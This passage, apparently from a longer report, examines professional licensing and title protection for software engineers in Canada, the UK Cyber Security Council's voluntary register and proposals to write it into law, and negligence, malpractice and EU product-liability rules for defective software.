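British Columbia has the most detailed definition. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Software Engineering Applicants* treats software as engineering if developing it required a systematic, disciplined and quantifiable approach, and if a failure is reasonably likely to harm life, health, property, economic interests, public welfare or the environment. Taken literally, this would cover a great deal of banking and payroll software. Yet the regulator also says that many people who develop software probably do not practise software engineering, and need not register if they avoid the title.

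In May 2025 the province's legislators gave the cabinet the power to exempt particular job titles, mainly because of worries about recruiting software engineers. The cabinet had not used this power by June 2026, according to the Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance's *Professional Governance Act Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). Meanwhile, the regulator has become stricter, and since 1 January 2026 it has enforced the rules against registered firms that give "engineer" titles to unregistered staff, as announced in Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Enforcement of Title for Firms Starts January 1* (2025). In *Op-ed from Kiersten Enemark* (2026), Enemark, an industry lobbyist, complains that technology companies across the province are receiving warning letters. She says Alberta became more competitive "overnight" after its exemption, but gives no figures.

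In June 2025 the regulator also took a step more useful for safety by publishing guidelines for engineers who work on security-critical software, covering the work from specification to maintenance. The guidelines are written for engineers, so they do little about developers who never register.

**Ontario** has recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering since 1999. Its regulator's guideline says that only licensed engineers, or people they supervise, may develop safety-critical software. But the public disputes have again been about job titles. In April 2024 the head of Secoda, a data management company in Toronto, said the regulator had given it fifteen days to remove the title from its website. *Engineering regulators stand firm* (Snyder, 2024) reported that the attorney general's office was not considering any change to the law. Ontario's *Professional Engineers Act* (1990)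 did not change between January 2025 and July 2026.

Since 1984, Ontario has also had an industrial exemption for some work on production machinery inside factories. The legislature voted in 2010 to end the exemption, but the government never brought the repeal into force and abandoned it in 2016.

Quebec has taken the title dispute to court and won. Microsoft Canada had asked holders of its "Microsoft Certified Systems Engineer" certificate to use only the initials, which avoided the word "engineer", but a Quebec judge later ruled that the company had broken the province's professional code by using the word in the programme. The province's engineering order has since joined the other eleven regulators in a statement that titles such as "software engineer" are for licensed people only. Engineers Canada's *Engineering regulators reiterate licensure requirements* says that regulators will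 first contact anyone who misuses the title and may then impose fines or take other measures.

### What a title achieves by itself

Engineers in Ontario had a protected title for fifteen years before the legislature reserved any work for them. Their association grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1923 to 1938, from 1,033 members to 2,371, and by about 11 per cent a year from 1938 to 1947. This suggests that a compulsory licence attracts more people than an optional title, but the comparison is rough because the war and its factories must account for some of the later increase.

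A more recent comparison comes from British Columbia, where technologists and technicians, who do technical work alongside engineers, are the only profession under the province's governance Act without reserved work. The table shows the number of people registered in four of the professions, for years when the technologists' body counted its members in the same way.

| Profession | Reserved work | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
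|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and geoscientists | Yes | 38,062 | 43,007 | +13% |
| Applied biologists | From September 2022 | 2,952 | 3,574 | +21% |
| Foresters | Yes | 5,499 | 4,952 | −10% |
| Technologists and technicians | No | 7,711 | 5,574 | −28% |

The technologists lost members fastest, which fits the idea that people will not keep paying for a title they do not need. But the foresters also lost members, even though they had reserved work. The number of biologists grew by about 11 per cent in 2021, before they had reserved work, and by only about 6 per cent a year in 2023 and 2024. When the biologists' regulator checked employers' job titles and profiles, it found that about 20 per cent of the jobs that might require registration did not comply.

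Provincial laws reserve some software work for licensed engineers, but almost nothing brings violations to light. Unlike Wyoming's water maps, most software never passes through a public office, and Parnas complained in 2002 that it was not clear which projects a licensed software engineer had to control. A regulator can find a job title with a web search, but would need inside knowledge of a company to find out who wrote its safety-critical code. This probably explains why the public cases concerned companies that handle invoices, photographs and business data. None of these companies was accused of building dangerous software without an engineer.

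The title did give regulators a reason to confront universities, which probably hastened the first accredited software degrees. It also lets the public identify people who have accepted a code of conduct and can lose their licence, although "P.Eng." already does this. But few developers have registered, even after more than 25 years of recognition. British Columbia's regulator counts just over 700 engineers and trainees working in software among its more than 45,000 registrants.

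## New registers for computing workers: voluntary in Britain, compulsory elsewhere

On paper, anyone in Alberta or Ontario whose software work counts as engineering must hold a licence. Britain's newest register for computing workers is voluntary. It covers cyber security and belongs to the UK Cyber Security Council, which the government created and mostly funds. The government has also helped many registrants with their fees. By April 2026 the register held more than 1,000 people, out of a workforce of roughly 143,000.

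### Five years from consultation to first title

The government's 2016 cyber security strategy concluded that the government should do more to develop the profession, and in 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport consulted on creating a council. *Professionalisation and Inclusion*, a study from the University of Warwick's CIM, notes that security workers already had ways to gain recognition. One British institute had received a royal charter that year, and an international body, ISC2, ran a widely known certificate, the CISSP. The department thought these schemes did not cover some kinds of expertise, and nobody had settled how one certificate compared with another.

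| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Government consults on a council | 2018 |
| Council launched | 2021 |
| Royal charter | 2022 |
| First chartered professionals | October 2023 |
| Six specialisms open | 2024 |
| Entry-level title opens to all applicants | April 2026 |

The Council had a charter and an assessed title within three years of its launch, while British civil engineers took more than seventy years to get both. It had public money from the start and could take most of what else it needed from existing bodies. Its structure closely resembles the Engineering Council's. It took some of its specialisms from an older scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, and wrote others from scratch. Warwick CIM found that this had left the requirements inconsistent in style and extent.

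Julia Evetts called this pattern "professionalization from above", and it is unusual in Britain. Florida's engineers founded a society to get a licensing law, so they already wanted the licence when it came, whereas the Cyber Security Council had to create its titles and then persuade security workers to want them.

### Four titles and six specialisms

The Council awards four titles, which in rising order are Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. For the upper three, an applicant also chooses a *specialism*, a branch of security work with its own requirements. She then goes through these steps:

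1. She applies to an organisation that the Council has licensed to assess her specialism. In 2025 there were four: the Chartered Institute of Information Security, CREST, The Cyber Scheme and ISC2.
2. Assessors judge her against the Council's standard, which Government Technology's *Tackling the Cyber Skills Gap* describes as covering competence, knowledge, skills and ethics.
3. If she succeeds, the Council adds her to the register.
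4. To stay on it, she has to complete 75 hours of professional development every three years.

The Council's careers framework names fifteen specialisms, but by the end of 2024 only six had titles: governance and risk management, security architecture and design, audit and assurance, incident response, security testing, and security operations. Two more, cyber security management and secure system development, were in pilot. A working group was considering whether people who secure industrial machinery needed their own specialism.

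Secure system development matters most to software developers because it is for people who build systems, while the six open specialisms are mainly for people who plan, check or defend them. The secure development specialism was still in pilot in March 2025, and the Council hoped to launch it over the following year. So seven years after the consultation, a programmer outside the pilot could not get a title for writing secure code. This is probably because testers and auditors already had examinations and professional bodies, which made their titles easier to set up. But many security flaws begin as programming mistakes, which a register of testers can only help to find afterwards.

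The licensed bodies had too few assessors, which limited how many applicants they could process. In the UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025*, the trustees also reported concerns about the quality of the assessors and their assessments, and promised a full review. Unlike fire engineering, security already had several organisations that tested people, but assessment still became a bottleneck at fewer than 400 new registrants a year.

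Partly for this reason, the Council assesses the entry-level title itself. *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants* (Salivio, 2026) reported that the Associate title opened for general applications in April 2026, after a pilot. It is meant for people who cannot get a first job because they lack experience. Applicants submit evidence in five areas of competence, which may come from a degree, an apprenticeship, a short intensive course, their own study or an earlier career. Holders of certain certificates can take a faster route.

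Unlike a newly chartered engineer, an Associate may never have worked in the field. The title could still help an employer choose among beginners, but with Associates included, the size of the register doesn't show how many experienced people are on it. If most future registrants are Associates, a client who hears that a consultant is "on the register" will learn little unless she asks which title he holds.

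### Who pays for the register

The Council approved 386 new registrants in the year to March 2025, up from 231 the year before, so the register probably held about 600 people if few had left. It had more than 1,000 in April 2026, which implies that roughly 400 joined over the next year. Growth had probably levelled off, even counting the first Associates, but the published total is too vague to be sure.

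This is much better than American software engineers managed in Texas or in the national examination. But Britain's security workers often had financial help, whereas American engineers paid for their own examinations. In 2024–25 a fund from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supported 110 people's registration, and the NCSC sponsored another 196. If all of them were among that year's new registrants, the government subsidised about four-fifths of the intake.

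The trustees acknowledged that growth had been slower than they forecast and that most registrants had joined through pilots, through government-funded routes, or by becoming assessors.

Public money also keeps the organisation running. Its income in 2024–25 was £1.51 million, of which £1.10 million was a grant from the same department. The grant covered about 90 per cent of the Council's spending. Professional titles brought in £223,490 and corporate membership £132,200. Some of the income from titles was also public money, because it came from the two government schemes.

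The department is gradually reducing its funding. The grant had fallen by nearly a third from the year before, and a new three-year agreement offers up to £1 million in 2025–26 and less each year afterwards. In the accounts, which the auditor signed in March 2026, the trustees forecast that the Council could pay its bills for at least another twelve months, but saw a "material uncertainty" about whether its commercial income would grow enough after that. The auditor warned that this could cast significant doubt on the charity's survival. The Council had £740,000 in unrestricted funds at the end of March 2025, or about seven months' spending.

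Income from titles was about £580 per new registrant. At that rate, the Council would need about 1,900 more registrants a year to replace the 2024–25 grant, or five times as many as it added that year. This estimate is rough, because some of the income presumably came from earlier registrants and assessing more people would cost more. Older institutions can rely on annual fees from members who joined decades ago, but a new one has to recruit members and raise money at the same time, and a voluntary title makes both harder.

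### A small share of the workforce

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates that about 143,000 people work in British cyber security. A register of 1,000 covers 0.7 per cent of them. *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), a government report, gives a narrower figure of 69,600 full-time jobs in firms that sell security products and services. The register covers at most 1.4 per cent of those jobs, since some registrants almost certainly work in banks, hospitals and government offices instead.

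The Engineering Council's register dates from the 1960s and covers about 4 per cent of the core engineering workforce, so the newer register's coverage is reasonable for its age. But one of the Cyber Security Council's stated objectives is for every cyber security professional to be registered, which would take about 370 years at 386 people a year.

### What the titles are worth to their holders

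Warwick CIM asked security workers for general comments on turning their field into a profession. Ten of the comments mentioned chartered status, and they split evenly on it. Ten people are too few to represent the workforce, but their reasons are informative.

One supporter thought chartered status was especially useful where clients need a lot of trust, such as in *penetration testing*, where a company hires people to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. Trust matters there because the client gives strangers access to its most sensitive systems and cannot easily tell whether they have missed something. Another supporter, who was just starting out, liked having a clear path to follow.

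The most damaging comment came from a holder of the title, who saw "absolutely no business or professional benefit" in it and complained that government buyers nearly always chose the cheapest contractor and that private firms mostly did not care about qualifications. Others feared that another certificate would keep newcomers out of a field that was already hard to enter. One commenter thought employers already relied too much on certificates and hired people who had taken a week-long course over people with experience.

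The chartered respondent made the same complaint that Trevor Burridge made about chartered software engineers in 1999. The government has subsidised titles more visibly than it has created demand for them. It pays people to register but, at least in this respondent's experience, does not reward bidders whose staff are registered.

The government may do more as an employer. It has agreed to pay for its own security staff to register, and it is building a cyber profession within the civil service. In *A new cyber profession for government*, a July 2026 blog post, a departmental security team describes mapping its jobs to the requirements for Practitioner, Principal and Chartered status. If promotion came to depend on a title, thousands of civil servants might have a practical reason to get one, without an Act of Parliament. For now, the post presents the titles as a career path, which is a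 weaker incentive.

Warwick CIM describes the Council's dilemma well. If the government makes registration compulsory in some sectors, workers are likely to see it as an imposed burden. If it waits for people to register by choice, slow growth will make any benefit seem distant. The study suggested concentrating on people early in their careers, who can keep and upgrade a title as they progress. The Associate title follows that approach, though it targets the people with the least influence over hiring.

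### Attempts to write the titles into law

In its 2024–25 accounts, the Council wrote that its ambition was for all cyber professionals to "be required to hold professional registration". It promised to look for suitable legislation, and a Bill was already on its way.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in the Commons in November 2025, updates the country's only cross-sector cyber security regulations, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It extends them to data centres and *managed service providers*, the companies that run other organisations' computer systems. They would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72. Because these duties fall on organisations, the Bill's supporters could argue about what competent staff an organisation needs without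 having to license every individual.

In January 2026 a committee of MPs received a proposal to add the titles to twelve of the Bill's clauses. Parliament published it as evidence from the UK Cyber Security Council, but the covering letter came from the commercial director of The Cyber Scheme, one of the four licensed assessors. The Cyber Scheme would gain customers if the titles had legal force. That does not make the proposal wrong, but MPs had reason to read it as the view of an interested party.

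Most of the twelve changes used the phrase "have regard to". Someone with a duty to have regard to something must normally consider it seriously, but may depart from it for a good reason. Under the proposal, a cloud company setting qualification rules for its security staff would have had to consider the titles. A regulator deciding whether to designate a firm as a critical supplier would have had to consider whether the firm's security staff held a title or were working towards one.

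The letter promised not to mandate any single route to certification, but some of the draft changes went further. One would have obliged managed service providers to use staff "whose competence is demonstrated with regard to" the titles, which the explanation beneath described as requiring them to staff risk management with title holders. Another would have let ministers use later regulations to require such people for particular tasks, which is close to a power to create reserved work. A third would have required some of the regulators' own inspectors to hold a title or be working towards one.

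The Lords considered a different approach in September. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a new clause from Baroness Northover that would have given the Council statutory functions: accrediting the qualifications and titles of security staff in regulated organisations, monitoring the supply of and demand for qualified people, and auditing how far those organisations employed or had access to them. Regulators would have had to have regard to its findings.

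Northover's clause would not have required anyone to register, but it would have given employers a reason to ask for the titles, because the Council would have audited whether companies employed people who held them. This is probably the mildest measure that could break Burridge's cycle. The Council would have had a conflict of interest, since it awarded the titles and charged for them. The clause made the Council accountable to ministers, but that would not have removed the conflict.

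Another proposal on the same list would give Parliament a different way to settle who is competent. Lord Clement-Jones wanted a regulated company to be presumed to have met a legal duty if it complied with a recognised security standard covering that duty, unless the regulator had good grounds to think otherwise. Certification under such standards covers organisations and their procedures rather than people, much as ASME accredits companies that make boilers.

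The government's own amendment would let ministers give a company orders where a supplier's goods or services might threaten national security, including an order to appoint a "skilled person" to help it comply. Ministers would have to approve the choice, and could rely on a list from GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs. This was the only place where the government's amendments dealt with an individual's expertise, and it did not mention the Council's register.

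Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, so an amendment that the government opposes cannot pass at that stage. By early December 2026 the Bill had not become law, so neither had any of these proposals. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Lords would take up the Bill again on 7 December.

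Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported in November that the Bill had been in development for more than five years. In about the same time, the government had gone from consulting on a voluntary register to having the first chartered professionals on it. A Lords committee complained that month that the Bill still fell short of the security standards the country needed.

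### What a compulsory register would need

Many English building inspectors could not finish their assessments in two years, and registering the security workforce that quickly would be much harder. Assessing 143,000 people in two years would mean 71,500 a year, about 185 times as many as the Council approved in 2024–25. A law covering only a few senior jobs in regulated organisations would require far fewer assessments, but the Council would still have to find assessors and settle its doubts about their quality first.

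Somebody would also have to decide which jobs the law covered. The Council's specialisms are the obvious list, but they do not match the labour market well. Warwick CIM cites the government's 2025 survey, in which 16 per cent of businesses reported trouble filling security jobs outside all the specialisms, putting these jobs level with the fourth hardest category to fill. Warwick's suggestions for filling the gap include the human side of security, such as training staff to recognise an attack.

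Bias in the standard also matters more when registration is compulsory. Sociologists use the term *social closure* for a group keeping opportunities to itself by admitting some people and excluding others. A licence does this deliberately, so its defenders have to show that it excludes people for being incompetent rather than for being unfamiliar. When Warwick CIM compared security workers' own expertise with the specialisms, men on average matched better than women and non-binary people in all but three specialisms, and white respondents matched better than other groups in every one.

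This does not show that the specialisms are unfair. The sample may have been unrepresentative, some groups may rate themselves more generously, and unequal access to training may have produced real differences in expertise. Warwick CIM also lists the possibility that the specialisms favour some groups' expertise over others'. A badly drawn specialism could keep someone out of a job under a compulsory scheme, rather than just deny her a title as under a voluntary one, so it would be sensible to find out which explanation is right before passing a law.

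Age mattered less, since younger respondents matched the specialisms about as well as older ones. Warwick CIM suggests that some of the younger respondents may have taken security degrees that did not exist when the older ones were students.

Nobody appears to have tested whether registered people make systems more secure, let alone whether they write better software. The Council's plans for 2025–26 included work on the value and impact of its titles, so it had not yet settled even their effect on the profession. The register's growth does not show whether registration has these benefits, because the government paid for so much of it.

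The Bill could make a proper test possible. If regulated organisations have to report serious incidents in a standard form, Britain will have the kind of failure record that engineers never had for buildings. Northover's audit would have shown which organisations employ registered staff. With both sets of data, a researcher could compare incident rates at similar organisations with and without registered staff.

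She would have to account for why organisations chose to employ them, as with the factory owners who paid for boiler inspection in Victorian Manchester. A company that pays for chartered security staff probably also updates its software promptly and keeps backups. Skilled staff would also notice and report attacks that other companies missed, which would make their companies look worse. The fairest comparison would follow the same organisations before and after a rule required them to hire registered people.

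## Who pays when software fails: negligence, malpractice and product liability

A security consultant on Britain's new register can lose her title for bad work, but that does not compensate the client whose systems she left vulnerable. The client has to rely on liability law, which courts can apply even to an occupation with no licence, degree or national society. American courts have mostly refused to hold software developers to a professional standard. From 9 December 2026, by contrast, the European Union will make companies pay for certain harm from defective software even if nobody was careless.

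### A claim over a footbridge

Suppose an American town hires an engineer to design a footbridge. Under national guidelines, she should design the deck for a crowd weighing 90 pounds per square foot, but she mistakenly uses 40, the figure for house floors. The deck sags during a festival. Everyone gets off safely, but the town has to spend $300,000 on a new deck. It sues her for professional negligence, and the claim involves six points.

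1. **Duty.** The engineer must owe the town a duty to take care. She does, because she agreed to do the work as an engineer.
2. **Standard.** The court compares her with competent members of her profession. A competent bridge designer would have used the 90-pound figure.
3. **Expert evidence.** Jurors do not know how engineers choose loads, so the town calls another engineer to explain it. The defendant can call an expert of her own.
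4. **Cause and loss.** The town has to show that a deck designed for 90 pounds would have held. If the builder's steel was so weak that any design would have sagged, the claim against her fails.
5. **Insurance.** Her professional insurer defends her and pays the damages up to the limit of the policy. Without it, the town might win its case against someone who cannot pay.
6. **Time.** The town has a few years to sue. Most states also set a final cut-off for building work, often about ten years after completion, even if the defect has not shown itself by then.

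Expert evidence matters somewhat less in such cases than it once did. Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, describes the change in *Software as a Profession* (2020). Courts used to treat engineers and architects like doctors, whose peers alone could say what good practice was. As building became more of a science, judges became more willing to accept other evidence. In a 1953 California case, a builder had spaced a roof's rafters 36 inches apart instead of the customary 24, and the court found his stress formula more persuasive than an architect's testimony about custom. Thirty years later, a federal appeals court thought jurors could understand without an engineer's help why a stairway made of thinner steel than specified had collapsed. Other courts still require a professional witness.

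### The same town buys a program

The town then buys a program to send its water bills. The developer forgot that a meter starts again from zero after 99,999, so the program bills some households $0. The town loses $300,000 before anyone notices. The mistake is as elementary as the engineer's and the loss is the same, but the town will probably recover little or nothing, for three reasons.

- **The contract.** Software suppliers usually sell under terms that disclaim warranties and limit damages. American courts routinely enforce these terms, even when the customer had no chance to negotiate them.
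- **The economic loss rule.** Someone who carelessly causes a purely financial loss, without injury or damage to property, usually does not have to pay for it. Between strangers, the rule prevents unlimited claims. Between a supplier and a customer, it leaves them to divide the risk in their contract.
- **No recognised profession.** Professional malpractice is an exception to the economic loss rule, which is why the town could sue its engineer. A professional can promise careful work but cannot guarantee a result, and the client usually cannot check the work. Courts have not extended the exception to developers.

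In *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, a student note in the *New York University Law Review*, Musser (2025) calls the result "near-immunity". The rule varies between states. The federal government has sometimes penalised companies for poor security, but those penalties do not compensate customers.

When software injures someone, however, courts have let claims proceed, including those over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a chip that stalled a truck in a junction. In a South Carolina case about a baby monitor whose alarm failed, the parents lost because their expert evidence was too weak, but the court accepted that a better-supported claim of defective design could have gone ahead. Most programs don't control anything that can hurt people, so their makers rarely face such claims.

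### One to five successful cases

Some customers have tried to get round these obstacles by suing for "computer malpractice". Cem Kaner, a software tester and lawyer who later joined Knight and Leveson's task force on licensing, reviewed these suits in *Computer Malpractice* (1996, updated 2000). He counted between one and five successful suits in the United States, depending on what counts as malpractice.

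The leading case dates from 1979. A salesman for the National Cash Register Company (NCR) studied the business of Chatlos Systems and recommended a computer that never did several of the things he had promised. Chatlos won damages for breach of contract, but the court refused in a footnote to "create a new tort". It saw no reason why technical complexity or importance to business should bring greater liability. Other courts have quoted that footnote since.

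Kaner thought the only unambiguously successful malpractice claim was an Indiana case of 1986. The court held that programmers who claim a skill must show the skill that well-informed members of their trade ordinarily have. The programming firm had known that it lacked the expertise for the job and should have known that its customer was relying on it. In 1989 a client of the accountants Ernst & Whinney won a claim over advice on choosing a computer system, partly by showing that the firm had broken its own practice guidelines. On Choi's narrower reading of both cases, there may have been no clear successes. He treats the Indiana court's comparison of programmers with doctors and lawyers as a side remark, and notes that the appeal court in the 1989 case upheld the verdict only because it judged the use of a professional standard to be a harmless error.

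Customers have sometimes done better with ordinary negligence. In 1991 a Wang Laboratories engineer trying to repair a Louisiana clinic's computer corrupted its last backup disk, destroying five years of medical and accounting records. The clinic could not prove gross negligence, which would have overridden the limit on damages in its contract, but the court let it sue for ordinary negligence.

The position on software malpractice has hardly changed. Choi listed rulings up to 2014, including cases under New York, Michigan and Minnesota law, and described the courts' rejection of malpractice claims as uniform. At the end of 2025 Musser still named the lack of a licence as one of the main barriers to such claims.

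Judges usually decide whether an occupation is a profession from a list of traits: long training, a code of ethics, discipline for those who break it, a commitment to the public good and a compulsory licence. In 2013 a federal court in Florida held that an occupation is not a profession if people can enter it without a degree or a state licence. That test would have excluded many respected American engineers of the 1930s, whom state boards licensed on experience alone. It also does not fit the history of the older design professions, because Maine's highest court compared an architect's responsibility with a lawyer's or a doctor's in 1896, before any state licensed architects.

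### Would a licence bring the lawsuits?

In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, Knight and Leveson warned that a licence would remove the courts' reason for dismissing malpractice suits. Licensed developers would then need insurance, which in some professions cost an individual as much as $50,000 a year. They worried more about the effect on software engineering practice. Lawyers, jurors, judges and insurers, few of them engineers, would decide whether a developer had been negligent. Insurers would then tell their customers to avoid whatever juries had punished, and offer lower premiums to those who complied. Knight and Leveson feared that courts and insurers might over time decide what good practice was, and that a developer might have to choose between the method she thought safest and the one easiest to defend in court.

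Law and Kim found that licensing doctors led to more malpractice suits, which supports the first part of the warning. Kaner adds that a malpractice suit is more dangerous to the defendant than an ordinary one. Courts that would uphold a limit on damages for simple negligence reject it for malpractice as contrary to public policy. The client may also have longer to sue. As a lawyer, Kaner risked liability even for a foolish suggestion to a stranger at a cocktail party.

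His own title had created this exposure for him. He held a certificate as a "quality engineer", and in 1993 his insurer told him that his policy covered legal malpractice but not engineering malpractice. This did not bother him much, because he generally approved of holding people responsible for incompetent work. He later learned that California made it a crime for an unregistered person to use that title, and eventually let the certificate lapse.

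According to Kaner, anyone who claims to be a professional engineer can be sued for engineering malpractice, licensed or not. The 44 software engineers whom Texas had licensed by 2002 therefore probably took on a liability that their unlicensed colleagues avoided, and the licence reserved no work for them. This may be another reason so few people applied, although nobody seems to have asked them.

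The second part of the warning is less convincing. Insurers' inspection records helped ASME write a good boiler code because boilers failed one at a time and left evidence about the cause. But a software fault exists in every copy of a program, so thousands of customers may claim in the same week, and an insurer can learn little from the quiet years before that. So bad advice from insurers is a real risk for software, but for a different reason from the one Knight and Leveson gave.

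### Choi's case: developers as doctors

Choi wants courts to recognise software development as a profession without waiting for a licence. He thinks the list of traits rests on outdated sociology and that judges should look at the nature of the work. He proposes three conditions:

- bad outcomes are a regular part of the practice;
- they result from uncertainty in the field's science, which competent people cannot remove;
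- society needs the work, including in the cases most likely to go wrong.

Medicine meets all three, since a good surgeon will lose some patients and the sickest people still need surgeons. Choi argues that software does too. Experts agree that any substantial program will contain faults, no method has made such programs reliably safe, and people can no longer avoid depending on them.

Recognition as a profession would change what the jury decides. In an ordinary negligence case, jurors ask what a reasonable person would have done, and may find a whole industry's habits unreasonable. In a malpractice case, they ask whether the defendant followed the customs of her profession, and if she did, she will almost always win. Choi describes the app that Iowa's Democratic Party used to report votes in its 2020 caucuses. A small, inexperienced team built it in under two months on a tight budget, and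 nobody tested it independently. It crashed on caucus night and misreported some results. The developers said their efforts were proportionate to a simple task. Under Choi's standard, other developers would testify about whether competent people release such an app without independent testing.

This partly answers Knight and Leveson, because jurors would not invent the standard. Choi also expects the lawsuits to make developers work out what their customs are, which no standards body has done in much detail. But jurors would still have to choose between experts who disagreed, and a weak custom would protect everyone who followed it. Musser points out that juries can override custom in exceptional cases, though that would bring back some of the second-guessing Choi wants to avoid.

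Choi's argument is awkward for the campaign to license software engineers, because he thinks engineers are the wrong model. Builders can now calculate whether a structure is safe, so courts have less need to defer to engineers, and ordinary negligence is enough. On his view, software qualifies as a profession because developers cannot make that kind of calculation for programs. If they learned to make programs reliably safe, they would lose the special standard.

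His proposal also has a practical weakness, because malpractice suits are usually against individuals and most developers are employees of large companies. Choi suggests that developers could form partnerships, as lawyers do, and buy malpractice insurance. He also notes that software teams keep better records of who did what than hospitals do. Musser is "deeply skeptical" because even very large companies struggle to insure against a fault that affects all their customers at once.

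### Musser's limit on who may sue

Musser also wants to use malpractice law, but mainly to limit claims. Most American reform proposals would make suppliers pay only for *vulnerabilities*, faults that an attacker can exploit. He compares two disasters that each caused losses of about $10 billion. In 2017 Russian state hackers hid the NotPetya malware in accounting software from Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company that could hardly have stopped them. In 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike rushed out a faulty update, apparently without proper testing, and shut down computers around the world. Under nearly all the proposals, Linkos might have to pay but CrowdStrike would not.

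He would instead let customers sue over any kind of fault, but only if they had a contract with the developer or a relationship close to one ("near-privity", from *privity*, the legal term for a contractual relationship). A third party could sue only if the developer had a financial interest in doing the work, she belonged to a small group the work was meant to benefit, and she lost money by relying on it in a way the developer intended. Suppliers could no longer use the small print to disclaim all liability.

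Under this rule, the town could sue over its missing water bills. An airline that used CrowdStrike's software could sue CrowdStrike, but its stranded passengers could not. Volunteers who publish free code could not be sued, since they have no contract with the people who use it. Musser accepts that victims of a data breach would often have no claim, but argues that the company they gave their data to usually loses far more than any one victim and has a better reason to sue.

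The rule suits software that a supplier builds for one client, the kind that worried participants at the 1968 Garmisch conference, because the client relies on the developer's judgement much as the town relied on its engineer's. It suits mass-market packages less well. A company with ten million customers has a contract with each of them, and Musser concedes that one bad update could still bankrupt it. His rule would also probably need a statute, and he saw no particular interest from the Trump administration.

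### Europe makes the manufacturer pay

EU product liability law focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct. Manufacturers have been strictly liable for defective products since 1985, and *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates those rules and expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

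Suppose a company sells a smart thermostat in 2027 and a year later sends out an update that leaves the heating running all night. A fire damages the owner's kitchen and destroys her only copies of the family photographs. She has to prove that the thermostat was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, how it works with other products, and any cybersecurity rules that affect safety. If the company later releases a better version, that does not by itself prove the earlier one was defective.

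The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Heating that will not turn off probably qualifies. The court presumes that the defect caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link if the owner shows that it is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

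America's Steamboat Act of 1838 included a similar presumption, but it achieved little, partly because many owners had no money. The directive reduces that problem by making importers, and in some cases warehouses, distributors and online marketplaces, liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU or the victim cannot identify anyone responsible.

**Damage.** The owner can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for the kitchen and the photographs. She cannot claim for the thermostat itself, for property she uses only for work, or for data she uses for work, even in part. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a European town that had lost its water revenue.

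**Exemptions.** A company escapes liability if it proves, for instance, that compliance with the law caused the defect, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can normally also escape by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software or an update under its control, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The thermostat company is therefore liable for its update, and would also have been liable if it had left a dangerous fault unrepaired.

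The company cannot exclude any of this in its terms and conditions, which removes the first obstacle the American town faced. The owner has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to sue normally expires after ten years.

Many governments will miss the deadline for putting the directive into national law. In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), bringing the total to at least four of the twenty-seven. In November, the Swedish parliament's civil affairs committee backed a bill that would not take effect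 until 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Northern Ireland must also apply the directive, according to *Transposition Time*, an update from the law firm CMS.

The delays matter because a directive generally binds governments, not companies, until national law puts it into effect. For a while, a victim's rights may depend on the country where she sues. The national laws will also differ slightly, and Finland, for example, will not let companies argue in their defense that a defect was undiscoverable.

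### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The directive lets people claim compensation after an accident but contains few rules about how to build software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, sets some for most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, although products such as cars and medical devices have their own rules. A manufacturer must assess the security risks, sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It must also declare that the product complies and mark it "CE". Most manufacturers can assess compliance themselves, but some higher-risk products need an outside assessor.

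Under the Act as adopted, from 11 September 2026 manufacturers have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Unlike the directive, the Act is a regulation, so it binds companies without a national law, though governments still have to arrange enforcement. A committee of the German parliament cleared a bill to do this in October, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026).

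The two laws reinforce each other. If a product breaks one of the Act's safety-related security rules and an attacker does the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent, the victim can ask the court to presume a defect. Proving a breach of a written rule is usually easier than proving that a complicated program was badly designed. The ACM's panel complained in 2000 that software had nothing like a building code. The Act is a partial building code, limited to security and written in general terms, much as Leveson recommended after studying the boiler laws.

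### Does a liable company need licensed developers?

The systems differ in who pays and what the victim has to show.

| | Ordinary negligence (US) | Professional malpractice (US) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The careless person or company | The professional, usually through an insurer | The manufacturer, or sometimes its importer or seller |
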